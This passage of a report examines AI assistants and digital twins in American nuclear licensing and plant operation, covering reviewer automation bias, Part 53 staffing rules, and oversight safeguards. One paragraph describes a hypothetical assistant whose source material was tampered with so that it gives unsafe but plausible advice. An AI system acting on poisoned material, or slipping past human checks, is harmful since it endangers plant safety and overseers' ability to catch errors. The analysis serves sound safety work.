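He gives reasons for optimism besides the lack of haste. A submission may go through preliminary analysis, technical review and management oversight, with independent verification for new technical issues and sometimes public comment. Reviewers must write down their reasons, which forces them to engage with the evidence and lets others challenge their reasoning.

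These layers of review help only if the reviewers at each layer look at the evidence. If three reviewers each read the full record and independently catch half of its errors, 12.5% of the errors get through. If two of them read only an AI summary that leaves the errors out, 50% get through, even though the file still has three signatures. If reviewers copy their written reasons from the AI, those reasons may not reflect any review of the evidence either.

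Licensing reviewers may also have less time. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reported that an executive order gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on new reactors. Oak Ridge and the AI company Atomic Canyon announced plans to automate parts of the review. Eighteen months is still far longer than a pilot or a control-room crew has to make a decision, but Stein warns that formal checks won't be enough if schedule pressure discourages people from questioning the AI.

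Applicants are using AI too. Bill Gates said in October 2026 that TerraPower, the reactor company he founded, uses AI to check its designs (Cowboy State Daily, *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026). Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets his team's documents 70% to 90% of the way to completion and that the expert remains responsible for them. Harter's percentages are an impression, not a measurement. If the applicant and the regulator use similar models, both models could miss the same problem.

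### Which of his analogies carry over

Stein calls his paper anticipatory and acknowledges that direct evidence is limited, because regulators have barely begun to use these tools on a large scale. The paper's evidence comes from other fields, and some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

The experiment in which a biased AI misled clinicians is probably the closest match to a reviewer's work. Like reviewers, the clinicians judged written evidence and images with no emergency under way. But each worked alone and couldn't send the case back with questions, as regulators routinely do. The experiment supports the claim that a plausible wrong answer can mislead experts, but it doesn't show that the error would survive months of review.

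Stein also uses the example of the Patriot missile system, whose operators shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The operators had far less time than any reviewer, so the case is weak evidence of how a reviewer reads a report. Stein focuses more on the organisation behind them. A later analysis attributed the shootdowns to training that put too little emphasis on independently checking the system's classifications. The training problem is relevant to reviewers, because an agency can also unintentionally teach its staff that checking the machine is a waste of time.

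Air France 447 is a weaker analogy because the pilots had to take over the aircraft within seconds, while a reviewer who loses an AI tool can take longer. Stein himself says that the accident shouldn't be reduced to automation bias.

His predictions about slow review have the least support. He bases those about habituation, skill loss and diffused responsibility largely on research into faster work, and extends the findings to months or years. This is plausible, and long exposure might even make the effects stronger, but nobody has measured them in a regulator's office.

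The evidence that slow review protects people also comes from another field. Stein cites experiments on how time pressure changes people's choices between risky bets. One found little effect on choices that involved only gains, but a clear effect when losses were possible. Choosing a bet isn't much like finding a missing assumption in a safety case. Stein also cautions that time helps only if reviewers keep thinking independently.

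### His proposed practices

Stein wants a qualified reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, but only for the most important findings, where an undetected error could do enough harm to justify the extra work. In the steam-generator case, an engineer would estimate the clogging from the camera images before looking at the twin's forecast. This method works as well for twins as for summaries, and a disagreement between the engineer and the twin would be informative whichever was right.

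He also proposes displaying uncertainty and assumptions prominently, linking every AI finding to its source, doing some reviews without AI so that staff keep their skills, and naming the person responsible for each judgement. For a twin, the links would have to lead to the sensor readings and inspection results behind a forecast, rather than to a report that repeats the forecast.

He also wants agencies to monitor the reviewers' behaviour, for example by tracking how often they accept the AI's recommendations. A rising acceptance rate is ambiguous, because the AI may have improved. Planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch is a much better test, but a small test reveals little. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, an agency would need about 80 planted errors before the change and 80 after it to have a good chance of detecting the fall. A large agency could manage that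 over a few years, as long as someone reliably removed every planted error before a decision depended on it.

### AI assistants in American plants

In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the passage. The products involved mainly search and summarise documents, so the report doesn't mean that AI is helping to run most of the fleet.

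The best-known is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which Atomic Canyon (2026) made available across the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Staff can ask it technical questions or search for similar past events by meaning instead of exact keywords. Its early users include Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors according to Atomic Canyon and 21 according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the Spectrum article, reports that a competitor, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 American partners.

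This growth is fast, given that Diablo Canyon in California announced what its owner called the first on-site generative AI at an American nuclear plant only in late 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025) reports that the tool was meant only to help workers navigate technical documents. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear power for AI, AI for nuclear power* notes that the owner hoped to cut searches from hours to seconds.

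None of these figures shows how many people use the assistants, how often, or for which decisions. They also don't show how widely digital twins are used. An assistant that retrieves a pump's manual and maintenance history has no live estimate of the pump's condition, so it can't replace an inspection the way a forecast can.

An AI search tool can influence a safety decision. An engineer who asks whether a fault has happened before and gets no match may conclude that it hasn't, which would be an error of omission if the search missed a relevant report. But people also miss reports without AI. The warning from Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island, and a good search tool might have helped an engineer there find it if somebody had put it in the database.

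Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. It would guide staff through technical problems, making it more like a digital twin that gives advice, even if it never receives live data. The company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time. The assistant could still influence those decisions by determining which causes an engineer considers first.

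NIVA's answers cite source records, a practice Stein recommends. Utilities could log how often staff open those records before acting on an answer, and check whether the rate has fallen after a year. This would be an easy way to start collecting the direct evidence that Stein says is missing.

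## Rules and safeguards for twins that advise or act

American nuclear regulations have no separate licence or standard for digital twins, so a utility has to work out which existing requirements apply. That depends mainly on what the twin does. The rules for new plants changed in 2026, giving automation a larger role and letting owners propose smaller crews.

### How a twin's job determines the rules

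*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Digital Twins* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues at Oak Ridge, 2022) matches possible uses of a twin to the NRC's requirements.

| What the twin does | What the utility has to show |
|---|---|
| Displays estimates or diagnoses faults | The twin is independent of the control system, and its failure can't compromise a safety function |
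| Adjusts the plant's normal controls | A structured process produced the software, and its failure can't disable the protection system |
| Supports a safety calculation or a longer test interval | The model agrees with experiments, and its uncertainties are known |
| Trips the reactor or starts emergency cooling | The twin meets the full requirements for a safety system |

They don't expect anyone to give a twin the last of these jobs. Control systems get a lighter review than protection systems, but they can still cause a reactor to trip. In May 1996, staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama saved new settings in the feedwater control software. The software restarted and sent the pumps a zero-speed command for a few seconds. The water level fell and the reactor tripped from full power. Nobody at the plant had known that saving the settings would do this.

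The study is less consistent about twins that only advise. It describes their failure as more of a nuisance than a safety concern, but also warns that a software fault could lead an operator to take the wrong action even if the twin has no connection to safety equipment. The experiment in which a biased AI misled clinicians supports the warning. In the leaking vessel example, the twin can't block a shutdown, so it would pass a review that covered only its connections, but the crew would still fail to add water because of what the twin displayed.

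Muhlheim and colleagues also distinguish between announced failures, which are evident when they happen, and unannounced ones. Under one engineering standard with four levels of rigour, they suggest that a twin with announced failures might need only the lower two, while unannounced failures could call for any of the four. Slow sensor drift, unlike a blank screen, can go unnoticed, so a twin that is vulnerable to it should probably get a stricter review even if it only gives advice.

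The NRC has already licensed something close to a twin. Westinghouse's BEACON system combines a model of the reactor core with instrument readings to continuously estimate how close the fuel is to overheating. Plants that build BEACON into their operating rules can run under significantly looser limits. As with maintenance forecasts, the plant's safety then depends more on the estimate.

A utility can add some twins to an operating plant without asking the NRC first. It needs a licence amendment if, for example, a malfunction could more than minimally increase the consequences of an accident the utility has already analysed. But this test could easily miss a crew that gradually checks less, because that is not an equipment malfunction.

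### The NRC's human-factors review

The NRC uses NUREG-0711 to review how well a design suits the people who will run the plant. The guide's twelve elements include allocating functions between people and machines, testing the finished design with crews in a simulator, and monitoring human performance once the plant is running.

Simulator tests before start-up can show whether operators understand a twin's display and can work without it, but they are too short to reveal complacency. The monitoring element is better suited to detecting it, but only if the utility occasionally gives crews a wrong estimate in the simulator, because routine performance data would mostly show that the twin works.

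Research behind the NRC's guidance treats trust as a key factor in how operators use automation. According to Muhlheim and colleagues, operators are unlikely to use an automated system they don't trust, and they tend to trust a reliable one. Distrust is a sensible concern for a new twin, but once a twin has a long record of good advice, a reviewer should probably worry more about operators trusting it too much.

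### What Part 53 changes

Part 53 is a new set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is optional and leaves the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, in place, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. Reactors already running keep their existing licences, so most of the changes will affect plants not yet built.

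*General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), divides Part 53 plants into two classes. Plants that can deal with accidents without human action are "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, and all others are "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities.

| Subject | Older rules | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment other than the controls that can affect reactor power | Used only with an operator's knowledge and consent | Used only while an operator monitors the plant, except during load following |
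| Crew size | Minimum numbers in the regulation, with exemptions possible | A staffing plan that the NRC approves |
| Where operators work | An operator at the controls at all times | Operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from their location |
| Operator's licence | Individual | Individual, or a general licence at self-reliant plants |

The change in the first row matters most for digital twins. Under the older rules, operators have to know about a change and agree to it. The new rule, according to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, allows such equipment to be used "only while plant conditions are being monitored" by a licensed operator. That operator may notice a bad adjustment only after the twin has made it. Operators who are asked for consent can also get into the habit of approving every request within seconds, but asking them at least leaves a record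 of how often they refuse.

Load following means the plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand. Part 53 allows it if an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter limits than usual can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Only one of the three is necessary, and the general requirement for an operator to monitor the plant doesn't apply.

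These options offer very different protection against a twin's mistake. In the sensor drift example, the twin estimates power at 90% when it is really about 95%. To meet a grid request for 100%, a control system that uses the twin's estimate will raise the real power to about 105% without detecting an error. A protection system with its own accurate detectors could block the increase. An operator could too, but only by checking a source other than the twin.

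How much complacency matters also depends on which of the two classes a plant belongs to. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires safety features that credible human errors can't disable, whether someone does the wrong thing or fails to act. A plant shouldn't qualify if it depends on emergency pumps that its crew could wrongly cut back, as happened at Three Mile Island. At a plant that does qualify, an inattentive operator could still cause an expensive shutdown but should be much less able to turn an upset into a severe accident. This protection depends on how well the owner has analyzed what can go wrong and which human errors are credible.

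In Part 53, the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* also requires a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed when important barriers depend on them. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such indication. A twin that infers the valve's position from pressure and flow could be a valuable second source, but it probably wouldn't satisfy this requirement by itself.

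The same section requires good human-factors design wherever people support safety functions, which could include a maintenance office or a remote operating centre as well as the control room. This wider scope is welcome because a wrong forecast may do more harm in a maintenance schedule than on an operator's screen.

In 2022, Muhlheim and colleagues concluded that the regulations didn't explicitly address digital twins, autonomous control or machine learning, and that the staffing rules made it hard for a plant to replace operators with a twin. Part 53 largely removes the staffing obstacle for new plants. Its sections on operators define automation broadly but don't mention twins. The NRC has finished its main research project on twins and published two further reports on monitoring equipment condition in 2025. As of August 2025, it was still assessing possible guidance for twins.

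### Microreactors and operator licences

In May 2026, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* proposed Part 57, a separate set of rules for these reactors. According to an NRC summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing and qualification requirements would reflect operators' potentially smaller role. Power Magazine reports that a single licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

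The NRC's proposed licensing framework for microreactors left some questions about remote and autonomous operation open, and the agency asked for comments on them by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

The NRC is also revising Part 55, which covers operators' licences. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from February, gives April as the estimated date for a proposed rule. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), also a set of slides, lists the subjects the agency expected to address for advanced reactors, including alternatives to the minimum crew sizes, training provided by reactor vendors, and remote operation.

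### The case for smaller crews

Supporters of more automation have a reasonable safety argument as well as an economic one. Operators make mistakes, and at Three Mile Island they overrode equipment that was working. If a reactor can shut down and cool itself without help, a large crew may add more opportunities for error than protection. Operators at such a plant would also have less need for the manual skills that automation erodes.

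Muhlheim and colleagues write that twins could support automation that drastically reduces fixed operating and maintenance costs. A small reactor has less electricity to sell, so each crew member adds more to the price of that electricity. The NRC says that it and the industry expect Part 57 to save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, but mainly from fewer exemption requests and quicker reviews, so these figures don't estimate what smaller crews would save.

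HFES, the human-factors society, argues in its *Policy Statement on Nuclear Power* (2026) that even fully automated plants will need people to diagnose problems and manage shutdowns after events the designers didn't foresee. Its members work in this field and would benefit from the rules it wants, but it supports Part 53 and asks for better digital twins to help monitor risk in real time, so it isn't hostile to automation. It also wants the NRC to keep its current human-factors rules as a minimum and apply them when closed plants restart.

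The number of reactors one person can safely watch depends on whether the reactors have problems at the same time. Suppose an operator oversees ten reactors, each reactor has one upset a year, and each upset needs eight hours of attention. If the upsets are independent, a second reactor will need help before the first upset is over only about once in 12 years. But a storm could disturb several reactors at once, and a faulty update to a twin they all share could affect all ten within the same hour. An owner who proposes a small crew should therefore have to show that the crew can handle shared failures as well as the average workload.

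### Guidance written for AI

Regulators have also started to classify AI by how much it does without a person. The NRC's strategic plan for AI describes four notional levels, from systems that offer insight to fully autonomous ones. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of human oversight for infrastructure in general. The categories roughly correspond to those in NUREG-0711:

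| Who decides | NUREG-0711 | NRC's AI plan | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Operation by consent | Level 2, collaboration | Human in the loop |
| The machine acts, and a person can step in | Operation by exception | Level 3, operation | Human on the loop |
| The machine acts alone | Autonomous operation | Level 4, fully autonomous | Human out of the loop |

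Sharma and Pursiainen reserve their fourth mode, human in command, for crises and other strategic decisions. In this mode, people set the machine's goals and the limits within which it works.

All three schemes describe a person's formal role, but none can show whether an operator who approves an action has checked it. For example, two plants could both require approval for every action, but operators at one might reject bad advice while operators at the other approve everything.

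The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in 2024. It bases the level of care an AI system needs on the system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure, which makes the paper more useful than a scale based on autonomy alone. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) recommends it as a guide to how people and AI should work together. The paper sets out principles and creates no new legal duties. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards, designers should consider human factors from an early stage. These standards become binding on a utility when its national regulator adopts them.

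The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is both legally binding and written specifically for AI. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. They must be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard or override its output. Awareness is a weak remedy, since the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert had said they wouldn't. The power to override is more useful, but only if the operator has some reason to use it.

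As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. It doesn't name nuclear plants, but the wording is broad enough to include them. Many twins would probably still fall outside it, either because they only improve a plant's efficiency and so aren't safety components, or because they are built from a physical model and a Kalman filter and so may not count as AI. The Act would most clearly cover a machine-learning twin whose failure could endanger people.

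These duties have not taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply to critical-infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027.

### Who answers for what a twin does

Part 53 places the legal duties on the company that holds the plant's licence. The company must describe the responsibilities of its staff and of any automation, and keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. If an emergency requires a departure from the licence conditions, a licensed person with sufficient authority must approve it first, so a twin could recommend the departure but not authorise it.

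How to divide responsibility among people is much less clear. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems blur responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI security in infrastructure, describe a hypothetical grid operator who follows an unsafe recommendation from a vendor's assistant. Someone has tampered with the assistant's source material, but the advice looks consistent with procedure. One problem they identify is that the division of responsibility between vendor and operator is unclear.

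In the leaking vessel example, the crew accepts the wrong water level, but an engineer decided that the twin should give the gauge a weight of only 0.2. The vendor may have left leaks out of the model, and a manager may have removed the inspection that would have revealed the problem. Blaming the operator on shift would do little to prevent another failure.

The EU's Act at least gives duties to both the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. A utility could go further by naming the person who approved each of the twin's main settings and limits, as Stein proposes for judgements in a licensing review. It would also need to record the twin's estimates, each sensor's readings and what the operator could see at the time. Without those records, investigators may be unable to tell an unreasonable decision from a reasonable one based on a bad display.

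### When advice can become action

Muhlheim and colleagues report a suggestion from an NRC workshop that utilities first use twins on equipment that doesn't affect safety. This would build experience with little risk to safety, but it would provide weaker evidence of how well a twin performs in an accident, because a year of good advice about an ordinary pump would cover few of the conditions an emergency pump would face.

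The decision to give a twin more authority should depend on what engineers later find in the plant and on tests with known errors. A high acceptance rate is a poor guide, as it is for AI used by reviewers.

Muhlheim and colleagues describe a scheme in which the twin's authority changes with the plant's condition. In normal operation, the twin acts without notifying anyone. When a value moves away from normal, the twin acts and notifies the operator. Closer to a trip limit, it must request approval before acting.

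This gives people the most authority when mistakes matter most, but it has two problems. Operators who have had nothing to do in the normal range could suddenly have to approve an action in an unfamiliar situation. The twin may also not detect that the situation has changed. If a sensor drifted, the twin's estimate would still look normal, so the twin would keep the most freedom to act when it should lose it. A separate instrument should determine which stage applies.

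For infrastructure generally, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend advance approval for decisions with serious consequences and looser supervision for predictive maintenance. Looser supervision is questionable for nuclear plants, because predictive maintenance can include using a forecast to postpone a steam-generator inspection, and an error in that forecast could persist for years.

Thapa and colleagues favour "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has limited permissions, its actions are reversible where possible, and a person must approve important steps. The limits on permissions are probably the most dependable of these safeguards. Approval is weaker because the person may be in the position of the operator in their own grid example, who is tired, short of time and looking at advice that seems reasonable.

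In the NRC's accident analyses, a plant typically can't take credit for a manual action that operators would need to complete within 30 minutes of the start of an event. A utility could apply the same limit to the twin's commands. If a wrong command could cause serious harm in less than 30 minutes, the utility shouldn't count on the crew to reverse it. Either automatic protection has to handle the result or the twin shouldn't be able to issue the command.

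### Finding the twin's errors independently

Muhlheim and colleagues say in their design principles that operators need a separate way to see current, reliable values for essential quantities. They also suggest that an advisory twin could be that second source. This would work if the twin had its own sensors, because a twin that used the same sensors as the main display would repeat their errors.

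A separate instrument also has to be accurate enough to reveal the error. In the leaking vessel example, the gauge is typically off by 20 cm and the twin's estimate, if its assumptions hold, by about 9 cm. The normal difference between the estimate and a separate gauge of the same quality would then have a standard deviation of:

√(9² + 20²) ≈ 22 cm

If the alarm ignores differences smaller than three standard deviations, to avoid false alerts, it will sound only when the difference reaches 66 cm, so the twin's 40 cm error would not trigger it. With a gauge that is typically off by 5 cm, the threshold would be about 31 cm and the same error would trigger the alarm. A poor independent gauge could therefore give the crew unwarranted confidence.

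Sharma and Pursiainen point to another approach in international technical guidance, which is to place conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For example, a simple device could stop a twin from moving a control rod beyond a fixed position, whatever the twin calculates. The device can't check whether the twin's estimate is right, but it limits the damage when the estimate is wrong. It would also block some good commands, so the owner has to decide how much efficiency to give up.

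The crew also needs instructions for when the twin and a gauge disagree. Without them, operators may assume that the twin's familiar display is right and call a technician to fix the gauge. A cautious procedure would have them act on the less favourable reading until someone finds the cause, unless doing so could create another danger.

### Keeping and testing manual skill

Licensed operators in existing plants must keep practising and pass further tests to renew their licences, which last six years. As part of this requalification, they must make or take part in changes to the reactor's power. They can use a simulator for changes they haven't made at the plant. A senior operator can also get credit for directing someone else, but Muhlheim and colleagues doubt that this credit would apply when an autonomous system makes the change.

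If a twin makes most of the adjustments, operators will have to do more of their practice on the simulator. An instructor can repeat a difficult case there, or make the twin fail, without endangering the plant. But the simulator has to reproduce the twin's mistakes as well as the reactor's behaviour. If a utility updated the twin but left an old version in the simulator, operators would be training on a system they no longer use.

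Part 53 requires NRC-approved training, examination and proficiency programmes at both classes of plant, including those where accident safety doesn't depend on people. Perkins Coie notes that operators at these plants work under general licences instead of individual ones. Supporters of smaller crews could reasonably ask for less manual training there if the owner can show that nobody needs those skills in an emergency. HFES wants the existing licensing requirements kept as a minimum.

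Testing whether an operator can spot a wrong estimate from the twin takes more than one exercise. Someone who catches 70% of such errors has a 70% chance of passing a single test. Requiring three passes in a row cuts that to 34%, but it also fails 14% of operators who catch 95% of errors. A utility might do better to use these tests to assess the twin, the display and the training across all its crews, rather than to decide one person's licence on a few surprise tests. Operators might then also be more willing to discuss why they believed a wrong estimate.

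### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate protection system | A wrong estimate or command pushes the reactor past a limit | Separate equipment, testing and some unnecessary trips | Strong for fast upsets, weak for slow maintenance errors |
| Independent instruments | The twin's estimate is wrong but looks normal | Installation, calibration and time spent on false disagreements | Strong engineering case, little evidence on crews using twins |
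| Drills with a failing twin | The crew believes wrong advice or can't work without the twin | Simulator time and instructors | Moderate, mainly from aviation |
| Staged authority | The twin gets control before anyone knows its limits | Slower savings and more approvals | Limited and mostly indirect |
| Reporting of the twin's errors | The same mistake recurs at other plants | Staff time and possible embarrassment | Indirect, from existing event databases |

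A separate protection system should come first because it works even if no one notices the problem. Plants already have one, so the main task is to keep the twin from weakening it, for example through shared sensors or software.

Independent instruments are the best addition for a twin that advises on slow decisions. A camera inspection of a steam generator can correct a forecast years before any trip limit would matter. Instruments also make the other safeguards more useful, because drills need a second reading for crews to practice checking, and staged authority needs something other than the twin to determine the stage.

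Drills are relatively cheap for a plant that already has a simulator, but it is unclear how long their benefit lasts. A utility could start by giving each crew one drill a year with an unannounced twin failure, and add more if crews got worse at detecting the failures.

Less evidence supports giving a twin authority in stages. Laboratory results on automation that helps choose actions give some reason to move slowly, but they don't show where to set the limits of each stage. Moving slowly also allows more upsets if the twin would have prevented them. The better argument for stages is that a utility can reverse them, provided it still employs the people who would have to take the work back.

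Reporting can't stop the first failure, and current rules don't require reports of many useful cases. According to Muhlheim and colleagues, utilities must promptly notify the NRC of events such as emergency declarations, reactor trips and serious damage to safety barriers. If an operator notices that the twin's water level is 40 cm too high and disregards the reading, none of these events has occurred, so the NRC probably wouldn't find out. Another plant with the same twin might have a less attentive crew that misses the error.

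Part 53 already requires a programme for learning from operating experience, which could collect these cases. A useful report would give the twin's estimate, the independent reading, how long the error lasted, how someone found it and whether the crew had acted on the estimate. Utilities would need to report harmless errors as readily as damaging ones, which is more likely if reports don't automatically lead to penalties.
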